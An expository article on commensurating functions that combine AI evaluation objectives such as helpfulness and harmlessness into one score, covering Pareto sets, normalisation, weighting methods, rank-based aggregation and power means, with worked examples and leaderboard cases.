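# Combining several objectives into one score: commensurating functions and the choice of how broad each objective should be

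## Objectives, benchmarks and the step to one number

A commensurating function combines several scores into one. Such functions are useful to people who build, buy or regulate AI models, because they judge a model on many qualities, such as how helpful and accurate its answers are, how often they do harm, and what the model costs to run. The scores for these qualities come in different units and often conflict. A commensurating function puts them on one scale, so that each model gets a single score and the models can be ranked.

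Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined the term "commensurating function" for tests of AI models in *Position*, a paper on how AI systems might serve people whose values differ. The function combines a model's scores on several objectives into one number, and it can be as simple as an average. Someone has to choose the function, and a different choice can change which model ranks first.

### Benchmarks, objectives and leaderboards

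A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines it as one or more datasets together with a metric, which a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, uses nearly the same definition. The dataset holds the test questions, usually with the desired answers. The metric summarizes a model's successes and failures over the whole dataset in one number, such as the share of questions answered correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

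A benchmark's score already combines many results before anyone combines it with the scores of other benchmarks. A test of 1,000 questions yields 1,000 results, and accuracy reduces them to one number by counting every question equally.

An objective is a quality on which someone scores a model. Mathematically, it is a function from the model to a real number, with higher numbers being better. For qualities where less is better, such as cost, the evaluator flips the sign. The number can come from a benchmark, but Sorensen and colleagues also allow human preference votes, properties of the model itself, and the output of a reward model (a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers).

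### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues start from a set of objectives, O = {o₁, …, oₙ}, each of which the evaluator wants to maximize. The profile of a model M is its list of scores, (o₁(M), …, oₙ(M)).

A model M₁ is a Pareto improvement on a model M₂ when it is at least as good on every objective, oᵢ(M₁) ≥ oᵢ(M₂) for all i, and strictly better on at least one, oⱼ(M₁) > oⱼ(M₂) for some j. Someone who cares only about the objectives in O then has no reason to pick M₂ over M₁. The Pareto set consists of the models in a comparison that have no Pareto improvement among the others.

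A commensurating function f takes the whole profile and returns one number:

f(M) = f(o₁(M), …, oₙ(M))

Sorensen and colleagues call the result a scalar meta-objective, or more plainly, a combined score. Their definition allows a weighted sum w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ, but also a function that keeps one objective and ignores the rest. It doesn't require f to increase when an objective increases. If f does strictly increase in every objective, then f(M₁) > f(M₂) whenever M₁ is a Pareto improvement on M₂. No available model can then be a Pareto improvement on the one with the highest combined score, so that model must belong to the Pareto set. The choice of f still determines which member of the set scores highest.

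A multi-objective benchmark reports every model's performance on every objective and can work with more than one commensurating function. Its top models are the whole Pareto set, which Sorensen and colleagues warn can be quite large. If two models' scores on n objectives were unrelated, with no ties, the chance that one would beat the other on all of them, and so exclude it from the set, would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in two for two objectives and one in sixteen for five. Real Pareto sets are smaller than this suggests because a generally stronger model tends to do better on most tests, but each added objective still gives a weak model another chance to be best at something.

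For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues accept that a particular use may need a commensurating function to produce a ranking. Their condition is that whoever combines the objectives does so explicitly and still reports every objective for every model, so that a reader who dislikes the trade-off can propose another. They object to unstated trade-offs, as when developers lump helpfulness and harmlessness together and settle the balance through the mix of training data or vague human preferences.

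### Three models without a winner

Take three invented models, each with a score out of 100 for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| C | 55 | 90 | 72.5 |

Model A is more helpful but less harmless than model B, and B is more helpful but less harmless than model C. No model is a Pareto improvement on another, so all three are in the Pareto set, and the two columns of scores don't give a ranking by themselves. Averaging the two scores gives the order B, C, A. Ranking on helpfulness alone gives A, B, C, and ranking on harmlessness alone gives C, B, A. All three rules are commensurating functions under the definition, and the scores provide no basis for choosing between them. With a weighted sum, the top-ranked model depends on the weights.

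If we add a fourth model that scores (65, 75), its average of 70 places it above A. But B is a Pareto improvement on it, so nobody who can have B should want it. The guarantee about strictly increasing functions covers only first place and the order of any two models where one is a Pareto improvement on the other. Below first place, a combined score can rank a model that nobody should choose when B is available above one that is the best available for some users, here those who care mostly about helpfulness.

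Published leaderboards have the same structure. Xu, Mai and Liang, in *HELM Capabilities*, a Stanford leaderboard of March 2025, scored 22 language models on five tests:

- MMLU-Pro, for general knowledge across academic and professional fields
- GPQA, for reasoning at graduate level
- IFEval, for following instructions that a script can check
- WildBench, for dialogue
- Omni-MATH, for olympiad-style mathematics

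They rescaled WildBench's scores from 1–10 to 0–1 to match the others and ranked the models by the unweighted mean of the five scores.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest mean score across the five tests, 0.679, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674 and DeepSeek v3 with 0.665. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Palmyra-X-004 on IFEval, and DeepSeek v3 on WildBench. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's first place mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH. Its narrow lead of 0.005 in the mean is equivalent to 0.025 on a single test, or about 25 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH problems used.

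Under the definition of Sorensen and colleagues, at least four models on this leaderboard are in the Pareto set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and Palmyra-X-004 belong to it because each is alone in first place on a test, so no other model can be a Pareto improvement on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash belongs because it has the highest mean, and any Pareto improvement on it would have a higher one. Palmyra-X-004 was ninth in the published ranking, with a score of 0.609, but it would have been the best candidate for a company that needed a model to follow formatting instructions to the letter and little else.

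The scores in a profile are less certain than their decimals suggest. In Xu and colleagues' runs of MMLU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.729 and DeepSeek v3 scored 0.688, but on the benchmark's own leaderboard Gemini 1.5 Pro had 0.7025 and DeepSeek v3 had 0.7587, which reverses their order. Differences in prompting may explain part of the reversal, because MMLU-Pro had no official prompt for the setting that Xu and colleagues used, and they borrowed GPQA's. An objective based on a benchmark is a definite function only once details such as the prompt are fixed.

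### Why people want one number

The most ordinary reason to combine benchmark results into one number is that a buyer has to choose a model. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that a single metric allows quick and simple comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a current example, version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted 25%. The firm recommends it for comparing models but concedes that it may not apply directly to every use case. A software company that wants a model only for writing code is one such case, because the other three categories make up 75% of the index.

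The index also nests combined scores three levels deep. AA-Briefcase, its evaluation of long office projects, makes up 15% of the total. It combines three ratings, for task success, analytical quality and presentation, and each rating summarizes many separate checks and comparisons.

Tracking progress over years calls for one number for a different reason. Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart, and evaluators move to a harder one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that two models are comparable only if someone has run both on the same benchmark, which often has not happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore computes a Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It uses the results of models that have taken several benchmarks to estimate how hard each one is relative to the others, and gives a model a higher score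 for doing well on the harder ones. This stretches the definition of a commensurating function a little, because f in the formula above receives only the model's own scores, whereas Epoch's estimate of difficulty also uses the results of other models.

Sorensen and colleagues note that most techniques for training a model to align with human wishes optimise a single objective, so they require a commensurating function whether or not the developers think of it as one. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe such a function in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They trained Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a reply, the reply receives a single reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. They had two kinds of score to combine into that reward,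 a prediction of how much human raters would like the reply and a set of predictions of whether it kept to each of their rules. They averaged the rule scores, rescaled the average and the preference score separately because their ranges differed, and added the two, along with small automatic rewards for valid and concise replies. When they trained on preference alone, raters liked the replies much more often, but the model also broke the rules more often.

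The same team used a different function to combine the same objectives when picking the best of several candidate replies. They multiplied a preference term by the geometric mean of the rule scores (the nth root of their product) instead of adding.

For evaluation, Glaese and colleagues went back to two numbers. They plotted how often raters preferred a system's replies against how often it broke a rule when people tried to make it do so, because an agent that always declines to answer is harmless but not very useful. The version that combined reinforcement learning with the selection of replies did best on both axes, so it was a Pareto improvement on every other system in the plot and could be picked without a commensurating function. None of A, B and C is a Pareto improvement on the other two, so choosing among them does require one.

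### How broad is an objective?

The definitions take the set of objectives O as given, but somebody has to choose it. Sorensen and colleagues call the number of objectives and their level of abstraction, or how broad each one is, a difficult design decision. Harmlessness is a very broad objective. They suggest that a narrow one could be adherence to a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", an example they took from the work on Sparrow.

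Suppose a user asks a model whether to put her savings into the shares of one company, and the model tells her to go ahead. This violates the rule, and two raters would probably agree that it does. Their verdicts on harmlessness would depend on what they think of the company, the user's finances and the duties of a chatbot. The rule is easier to apply because it covers so little, but a model could follow it perfectly and still insult users. The full wording also makes an exception for general questions about investment, so even with an objective this narrow, raters have to judge where advice begins.

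Glaese and colleagues began with three goals (helpful, correct and harmless) and divided them into 23 rules. They added one of these rules for experiments comparing general with specific rules. It forbids any statement that "could be considered harmful", which makes it nearly as broad as the goal of harmlessness. The narrowest level is the single conversation, in which a rater marks a rule as kept or broken.

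It isn't always obvious which broad goal a narrow rule belongs under. Glaese and colleagues put a ban on financial advice under correctness, as a rule against misinformation, but most people would probably put it under harmlessness, since bad advice costs people money. If an evaluator reports one score for each goal, a model that recommends a share would lose marks for correctness under the first scheme and for harmlessness under the second. If the two goals carry different weights, the combined score would also differ.

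## Weighted sums, common scales and the meaning of weights

The average that ranked B ahead of C and A is the simplest case of a weighted sum. The evaluator multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the products:

f(M) = w₁o₁(M) + … + wₙoₙ(M)

By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) identifies as the default rule in suites of language tests such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU.

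Adding the two scores for each of A, B and C seemed reasonable because both objectives ran from 0 to 100. Real profiles mix accuracies, error rates, dollars and seconds, and even two accuracies may not be comparable. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, notes that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on GPQA but cluster near a ceiling of 0.95 on HellaSwag, an older test. Hudson argues that a weighted average of such scores mixes difficulty, scale and spread into one number that means little. Most evaluators therefore normalise scores before adding them.

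### Putting scores on a common scale

The easiest step is to flip the sign of objectives such as cost. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, does this before any rescaling. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report that compares models on tables of data, rescales to the range from 0 to 1 and then subtracts the result from 1, which is equivalent. Taking the reciprocal of the cost is not equivalent, because it makes the step from $1 to $2 about 55 times as large as the step from $10 to $11.

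Min-max normalisation then stretches each objective so that it runs from 0 to 1:

x = (o − min) / (max − min)

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, call this the most common approach in composite indicators, the indices that rank countries or universities by combining several measures. The minimum and maximum can be fixed in advance, as when Xu, Mai and Liang rescaled WildBench from its 1–10 range, or they can be the worst and best scores among the models compared. *TML-Bench* and *TabPFN-3* both use the second method, so on every task the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

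Min-max normalisation over the models being compared makes the result depend on which models are included. Among A, B and C, helpfulness runs from 55 to 90 and harmlessness from 40 to 90. After normalisation, B scores 0.429 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, while C scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, B leads C by 0.614 to 0.5. Suppose we add a model E that scores 10 for helpfulness and 85 for harmlessness. C is better than E on both counts, so nobody should pick E. But E extends the helpfulness range to 10–90, which raises B's normalised helpfulness to 0.75 and C's to 0.563. C now leads B by 0.781 to 0.775 although neither model has changed, so the maker of C could have produced this result by entering E.

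The arithmetic behind the reversal applies to every normalisation of this type. Subtracting the minimum lowers every model's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by the range can change the ranking because it is equivalent to dividing the weight by the range. With three models, the nominally equal weights were in the ratio 1/35 to 1/50, which put 59% of the weight on raw helpfulness. Adding E changes the ratio to 1/80 to 1/50 and reduces helpfulness's share to 38%.

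Fixed end points remove the dependence on E and, as Paruolo and colleagues point out, keep scores comparable from one edition of an index to the next. But somebody still has to choose the end points, and a wide range shrinks an objective's share of the total, just as E did.

Standardisation, which produces z-scores, uses the mean and the standard deviation in place of the end points:

x = (o − mean) / (standard deviation)

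Every objective then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The new scores still depend on which candidates are included. With equal weights, B leads C by 0.173 to −0.118 before E enters, but only by 0.391 to 0.389 afterwards. Paruolo and colleagues add that z-scores may work badly when a few extreme values stretch the distribution, and that they do not help comparison across years if the mean and standard deviation change. Z-scores can also magnify small differences near a ceiling. If every model refuses between 97% and 99% of harmful requests, the standard deviation is at most one point. A one-point gap on that test then counts for at least as much as a 15-point gap on a test whose standard deviation is 15, even if the one point is noise.

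On multiple-choice tests a model can score well above zero by guessing. Correction for chance gives such a model zero:

x = (o − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the expected share of correct guesses, 0.25 with four options and 0.1 with ten. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly gets 0.2 on the four-option test and 0.33 on the ten-option one. This is min-max scaling with the expected score from guessing as the minimum and a perfect score as the maximum, so a model's result doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) describes a similar practice at the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The leaderboard applies min-max with an estimated worst score to tests such as GPQA, and where a test has subtasks, it normalises each of them before averaging.

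The correction is based on the assumption that each answer is either reliably correct or a random guess among all the options. A model that can rule out two of four options on every question and picks at random between the other two gets a corrected score of 0.33, the same as one that can reliably answer a third of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Raw scores below chance become negative. The correction also changes the weights, since it multiplies a raw point by 1.33 on a four-option test and by 1.11 on a ten-option test.

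Researchers who train one model on several tasks often report its relative difference from a reference model on each task, (o − reference) / reference, where o is the model's result. This fails when the reference is close to zero, because small differences become huge percentages. Javaloy and colleagues ranked 14 training methods on five image tasks by their average relative difference. On one task, estimating the density of active pixels, the reference method had almost no error. Ranking the methods by the average over all five tasks gave exactly the same order as ranking them by that task alone. The method in third place in that order came last under every version of the approach that Javaloy and colleagues propose.

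### Ranks in place of scores

That approach, COPA, discards the units altogether and keeps only a model's relative rank on each objective. With higher scores being better, the formula is

u(M) = (number of models that score below M) / N

where N is the number of models. Javaloy and colleagues treat the models as a sample from a larger population. The relative rank is then an estimate of the cumulative distribution function, the share of that population that falls below a given score. For a continuous objective this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the objective measures, so 0.9 for accuracy and 0.9 for cost both mean "better than nine in ten".

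The estimate has a variance of u(1 − u)/N, which is largest for a model in the middle, at u = 1/2. The standard error for that model is about one percentage point with 2,148 models and 29 points with three.

To combine the objectives, COPA looks at the share of models that do better than M on each, multiplies these shares by the weights and takes a norm:

(Σ (wᵢrᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p), where rᵢ is the share of models ahead of M on objective i

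The model with the smallest result wins. When p = 1, the result is a weighted average of the model's ranks. As p grows, the result depends more on the model's worst weighted rank, and in the limit it depends only on that rank.

Javaloy and colleagues tried COPA on 2,148 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving equal importance to average benchmark score and carbon dioxide emissions. A plain weighted sum picked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for emissions. A variant that divides each objective by its best value picked GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 had the lowest emissions, so the larger model's emissions were about 90 times the best value, and no shortfall in performance could outweigh that. COPA picked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in roughly the top 18% on both objectives. Most people would call this a balanced choice,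 though the standard is partly circular, since COPA defines balance in terms of ranks and these figures are ranks.

The main weakness of ranks is that they ignore the size of differences. If three models score 90, 89 and 20, the gap of one point and the gap of 69 points both count as one place. Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge this and tell users to check the original scores before deciding. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of how inventive AI agents are, rejects rankings for the same reason. Its developers replaced the ranks in three optimisation contests with an absolute scale, using a logarithmic formula and the best and worst scores on the public leaderboards.

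Ranks also depend on which models are compared. COPA assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, but a leaderboard may contain many variants of one base model, and each variant moves other models up or down the ranking. Model E distorts the ranks in a similar way here. It does better than B on harmlessness, so B drops a place on that objective, while C loses no places.

| Equal weights | B | C | B, with E added | C, with E added |
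|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75 | 72.5 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Min-max | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| z-scores | 0.173 | −0.118 | 0.391 | 0.389 |
| Average share of models beaten | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.500 |

Only the raw scores are unaffected by E, and they were comparable only because someone designed both scales to run from 0 to 100.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness, both applied to the raw scores. The totals are

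A: 40 + 50w
B: 80 − 10w
C: 90 − 35w

C has the highest total when w is below 0.4, B when w is between 0.4 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3.

At each threshold, one option's advantage in helpfulness exactly offsets its deficit in harmlessness. B is 15 points more helpful than C and 10 points less harmless. At w = 0.4, one point of helpfulness is worth 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of a point of harmlessness, so the 15 points offset the 10. At w = 2/3, one point of helpfulness is worth two points of harmlessness, so A's 20-point advantage over B in helpfulness offsets its 40-point deficit in harmlessness. In general, wᵢ/wⱼ is the number of points objective j must gain to make up for losing one point on objective i.

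A buyer can sensibly say how many points of helpfulness she would give up for ten points of harmlessness, but it makes little sense to ask which matters more in the abstract. If an evaluator changes the unit for harmlessness, say from points out of 100 to harmful replies per thousand, the weight has to change too, or the score will trade one objective for the other at a different rate.

A weighted sum trades one objective against another at a fixed rate. A one-point gain in harmlessness offsets the same loss of helpfulness whether it is the tenth point or the ninetieth. Equal weighted gains also raise the score equally, whichever objective they come from. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses this property to prove a theorem about developers who train for the test. If a model trails the leader by Δ in the mean of m tests, it must gain mΔ in total to catch up. To find the smallest number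 of tests it has to train for, add its largest possible gains in descending order until they reach mΔ, and count them.

In COPA, the weights apply to ranks. Javaloy and colleagues explain that with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first objective counts as much as being in the top 75% on the second.

### Choosing the weights

Paruolo and colleagues describe budget allocation, a common way to set weights in which experts distribute 100 tokens over the objectives, with more for the important ones. But nobody tells the experts what range each objective covers, so an expert may give safety 50 tokens because safety is important, even though every candidate model is about equally safe.

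Decision analysts developed swing weighting to deal with this. The evaluator imagines a model with the worst score in the comparison on every objective, which for A, B and C would be a helpfulness of 55 and a harmlessness of 40. She picks the objective she would most like to raise from worst to best and gives that swing 100 points. Suppose it is harmlessness, from 40 to 90. She then rates the other swing, helpfulness from 55 to 90, relative to the first and gives it 60 points. Dividing each rating by their sum gives min-max weights of 0.625 for harmlessness and 0.375 for helpfulness, and B wins with 0.661 to C's 0.625.

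Adding model E widens the helpfulness range to 10–90, so the swing from worst to best is worth more to her. If she values every point of helpfulness equally, the swing's weight becomes 60 × 80/35, or about 137 points, and B still leads, by 0.771 to 0.747. The ranking reversed under min-max because the weights stayed at one half while the helpfulness range more than doubled. Swing weights prevent this reversal, provided that someone asks the weighting questions again whenever the range changes.

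Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes estimating weights with conjoint analysis, a survey technique from market research, instead of asking people for them directly. Respondents judge hypothetical systems that differ in, say, error rate and speed, and a statistical model estimates how much each level of each attribute adds to a system's appeal. Waggoner adds up these values over the levels of a metric, applies an increasing function to the sum to get the metric's weight, and combines the weights of different groups of people.

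Both steps leave a lot open. Conjoint analysis fixes the values for an attribute only up to a constant, and one common convention makes them add up to zero, which would make Waggoner's sum zero for every metric. The difference between the best and worst level avoids this problem and is the survey version of a swing. The choice of increasing function can also change which option wins, even when the respondents' answers stay the same. Waggoner lists linear, exponential and logistic functions as options. Suppose the utilities are 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the resulting weights are applied to the raw scores of A, B and C. The linear function gives helpfulness 67% of the weight, and A and B tie. The exponential function gives it 73% and A wins, while the logistic function gives it 55% and B wins.

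Weights can also come from statistics on the benchmarks themselves. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorts 452 public benchmarks by the kind of work they test and weights each one by the product of three factors between 0 and 1:

- discrimination, the spread of scores among the ten best recent models
- coverage, the share of recent models that have a score
- recency, how new those models are

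A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. Hudson uses the weights to scale the effect of head-to-head comparisons between models rather than to sum raw scores. The weights measure how much evidence a benchmark gives about the order of the leading models, not how much a bank should care about the skill. A specialised compliance test that few developers report gets a low weight, which Hudson lists as a known limitation.

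Someone who cannot settle on one set of weights can try many. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, draws sets of weights at random and scores each model by the share of sets under which it ranks first. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters, one for each objective, control which objectives tend to get more weight and how much the draws vary. When every parameter is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely.

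Steinle applied this to two collections of trustworthiness tests. TrustLLM covers 21 models on six objectives, including truthfulness and machine ethics, and DecodingTrust covers eight models on eight objectives. With all parameters at 1, GPT-4 won about 45% of the draws on TrustLLM, and Llama-2 won 56% on DecodingTrust. When Steinle raised the TrustLLM parameter for privacy from 1 to 2, which increases privacy's expected weight from 17% to 29%, a Llama-2 model took first place with 44% of the draws, and it won 99% when the parameter was 10.

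The method shows how much a choice depends on the weights, but drawing the weights evenly is not fully neutral, because the results also depend on the scale to which the weights apply. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, C wins 40% of the draws, A wins 33% and B wins 27%. B, the compromise, comes last because it wins over the narrowest range of weights. If the evaluator applies min-max before drawing the weights in the same way, A leads with 42%.

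Steinle concedes that the method may penalise models that often finish second. On TrustLLM, where sampling also replaced averaging inside each objective, the model ERNIE ranked second by averaging but won none of the draws, while Open Assistant, which ranked 17th of 21, won almost 10% of them.

### Nominal weight and real influence

An objective with a weight of 20% in an index usually doesn't decide a fifth of the result, though readers tend to assume it does. Paruolo and colleagues show why with the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration.

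Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the total is then 7/9, or 0.78, for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (The preprint gives 1/63 here, which does not fit its general formula.) Publications largely determine who ranks highest, simply because professors differ more in them.

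Standardising removes that problem, but correlated objectives can still influence the total more than their weights suggest. If all variances are 1 but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, because teaching and administration scores tend to rise and fall together. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula gives them equal weights.

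For real indices Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure, the main effect:

Sᵢ = V(E(f | xᵢ)) / V(f)

It gives the share of the variance in the combined score f that would disappear, on average, if everyone had the same value of xᵢ. Unlike a correlation, it also captures relationships that are not straight lines. They found large gaps between stated and real importance:

- In the 2009 Human Development Index, income had a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%, but their main effects were 0.84 and 0.81. The four indicators were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic".
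- In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% and about 9% of the influence, once the main effects are scaled to add up to 1.
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had equal weights of 2/7. Fixing one would have removed 67% of the variance and fixing the other 9%, because some groups were negatively correlated.

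Better weights would often not have fixed the mismatch between each objective's stated and actual importance. Paruolo and colleagues took five indices that add up their components and calculated the weights that would give each objective its stated importance, as measured by squared correlations. In four of the indices, at least one weight would have had to be negative.

AI benchmarks have the same problem. Javaloy and colleagues looked at methods for training image classifiers to handle unfamiliar kinds of images. Researchers usually compare these methods by average accuracy over several test sets, but accuracies differ much less on some sets than on others, and the sets with small differences have little effect on the ranking. Mixup ranks below two other methods on average accuracy but above both under every version of COPA that Javaloy and colleagues tried.

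The effect can even make an objective correlate negatively with the total. Among A, B and C, the equal-weight total correlates at 0.91 with harmlessness and −0.78 with helpfulness, so the more helpful models tend to get lower totals. Squaring the correlation would hide the negative sign, and the resulting 0.60 for helpfulness looks like substantial positive influence.

The weights can still be correct as rates of exchange between objectives. If every candidate passes a safety test, the test doesn't affect the ranking, nor should it, because it gives no reason to prefer one candidate over another. If the scores differed slightly, an evaluator who raised the test's weight until it had "its share" of the influence would sacrifice a lot on other objectives for tiny differences in safety. To choose a model, I would rely mainly on the rates of exchange, and use main effects to check a publisher's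 claims about its index.

### When adding scores is justified

The sum has so far been an assumption, but a theorem Gérard Debreu published in 1960 gives conditions under which a person's preferences must take that form. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the theorem a standard tool of decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The main condition is preferential independence, which means that how a person trades some objectives against each other does not depend on the levels of the others.

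A hospital comparing models on helpfulness, cost and harmlessness might pay an extra $1,000 a month for ten more points of helpfulness when harmlessness is 95. A sum can represent its preferences only if it would also pay that when harmlessness is 30. A hospital that would pay nothing to make a dangerous model more helpful violates this condition.

If the condition holds for every group of objectives, there are at least three objectives that matter, and preferences are complete, consistent and continuous, then some functions v₁, …, vₙ exist such that the person prefers the model with the higher value of

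v₁(o₁(M)) + … + vₙ(oₙ(M))

With only two objectives, independence is too weak on its own, and preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Here (a, q) denotes a model with helpfulness a and harmlessness q. If a person is indifferent between (a, q) and (b, p), and also between (b, r) and (c, q), the condition requires her to be indifferent between (a, r) and (c, p).

The theorem justifies adding the transformed scores vᵢ(oᵢ), but not the raw ones. Adding raw scores requires the further assumption that each vᵢ is linear, so that a rise in harmlessness from 40 to 50 is worth as much as one from 80 to 90. Many people would reject that assumption. Suppose harmlessness is the percentage of dangerous requests that a model handles safely, and a buyer cares about how many times the failure rate halves. Model A fails on 60% of these requests, model B on 20% and model C on 10%. Measured in halvings,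 the improvement from A to B is 1.58 times as large as the improvement from B to C, whereas in raw points it is four times as large.

On raw scores, B wins whenever a point of harmlessness is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points of helpfulness, which is a wide range. If the buyer counts halvings instead, B wins only when each halving is worth between 12.6 and 15 points of helpfulness. A wins below that range and C wins above it. None of the linear normalisations can reproduce this change, because they keep the relative sizes of the gaps between scores the same.

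John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual people's utilities, apart from a constant, but his theorem does not determine the weights. The first assumption is that each person has preferences over lotteries, meaning uncertain prospects with known probabilities, and that these preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so that a person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The second is that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms. The third is that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

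A benchmark score is not a utility of this kind, which is the main objection to putting objectives in the place of people and concluding that a combined score has to be a weighted sum. A harmlessness score is not derived from preferences over lotteries, so 65 for certain need not be as good as an even chance of 40 or 90. Suppose a buyer does not know which of two equally likely updates a supplier will release. In one case, the updates score (90, 90) and (40, 40) on two objectives. In the other, they score (90, 40) and (40, 90). The expected score on each objective is 65 in both cases, so Harsanyi's last condition would require her to be indifferent. But a buyer who especially wants to avoid a model that is bad at everything can rationally prefer the second case.

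The theorem fits better when the scores added are the utilities of the people a model affects, which are much harder to get than benchmark results.

### Models that no weights can select

Even with a free choice of weights, a weighted sum cannot pick every model in the Pareto set. Replace B by a model D that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness. A is more helpful than D but less harmless, and C is more harmless but less helpful, so D belongs to the Pareto set. The totals are

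A: 40 + 50w
D: 60 + 10w
C: 90 − 35w

A beats D when 40w > 20, so when w is above 0.5. C beats D when 45w < 30, so when w is below 2/3. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so D never wins.

On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, the straight line from A to C passes through a harmlessness of 68.6 at D's helpfulness of 70. D lies below the line and B, at 80, lies above it. That point on the line is a mixture of three sevenths of A and four sevenths of C. For any weights, a mixture's total is the average of its parts' totals, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the mixture beats D, then A or C must also beat D. By the same argument, with any number of objectives and models, a weighted sum can select only models on the outer edge of the convex hull, the region containing all the models and their mixtures. Stretching the axes moves the line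 and the points together, so D stays below the line under min-max or z-score scaling.

Vicuna-7B, in Steinle's DecodingTrust results, is a real model of this kind. It is in the Pareto set by the published scores, but the average of GPT-3.5's and Llama-2's scores is higher than Vicuna's on all eight objectives, so at least one of those two beats it under any weights. Seven of the eight models on DecodingTrust are in the Pareto set, but only four of them ever won a draw, even after 100 million draws. On TrustLLM, five of eleven did. With weighted sums, the winners need not converge to the Pareto set as the number of draws grows, although Steinle expected them to and found these results surprising.

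MPT-7B and RedPajama are absent because random draws rarely produce the weights that would put them first, not because of geometry. Each ties with Llama-2 at 100 for fairness and scores slightly higher on one test of robustness, so one or the other would come first if nearly all the weight were on those two objectives.

Steinle concludes that the models without a win would never, or almost never, be any user's best choice. That follows only if users' preferences are weighted sums of the raw scores. Suppose a buyer needs a harmlessness score of at least 60 and cares little about anything beyond it. She assigns a value of 0 to a score of 40, 90 to a score of 60, and 100 to a score of 90. Adding these values to the helpfulness scores gives 90 for A, 160 for D and 155 for C. D is therefore her best choice, and her preferences have the additive form that Debreu's theorem allows.

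Whether the limit matters depends partly on whether a buyer can mix models. A company that sends three sevenths of its queries to A and the rest to C gets an average of 70 for helpfulness and 68.6 for harmlessness. This matches D on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness, so a company that cares only about averages doesn't need D. D is still useful to a company that has to choose one model, or that cannot accept a harmlessness of 40 on any of its queries, but no weighted sum of the raw scores will rank it first.

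## Rules that limit how far strengths offset weaknesses

No weighted sum of the raw scores can select model D. Weighted sums allow full compensation, meaning a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another, however low. Other commensurating functions, some of which select D, make compensation harder as the weak score falls or rule it out altogether.

### The generalised mean

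The generalised mean, or power mean, covers several of these rules in one formula. For n positive scores with equal weights it is

M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

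| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p = 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90, 40) | 65 | 60 | 55.4 | 40 |
| C (55, 90) | 72.5 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 55 |
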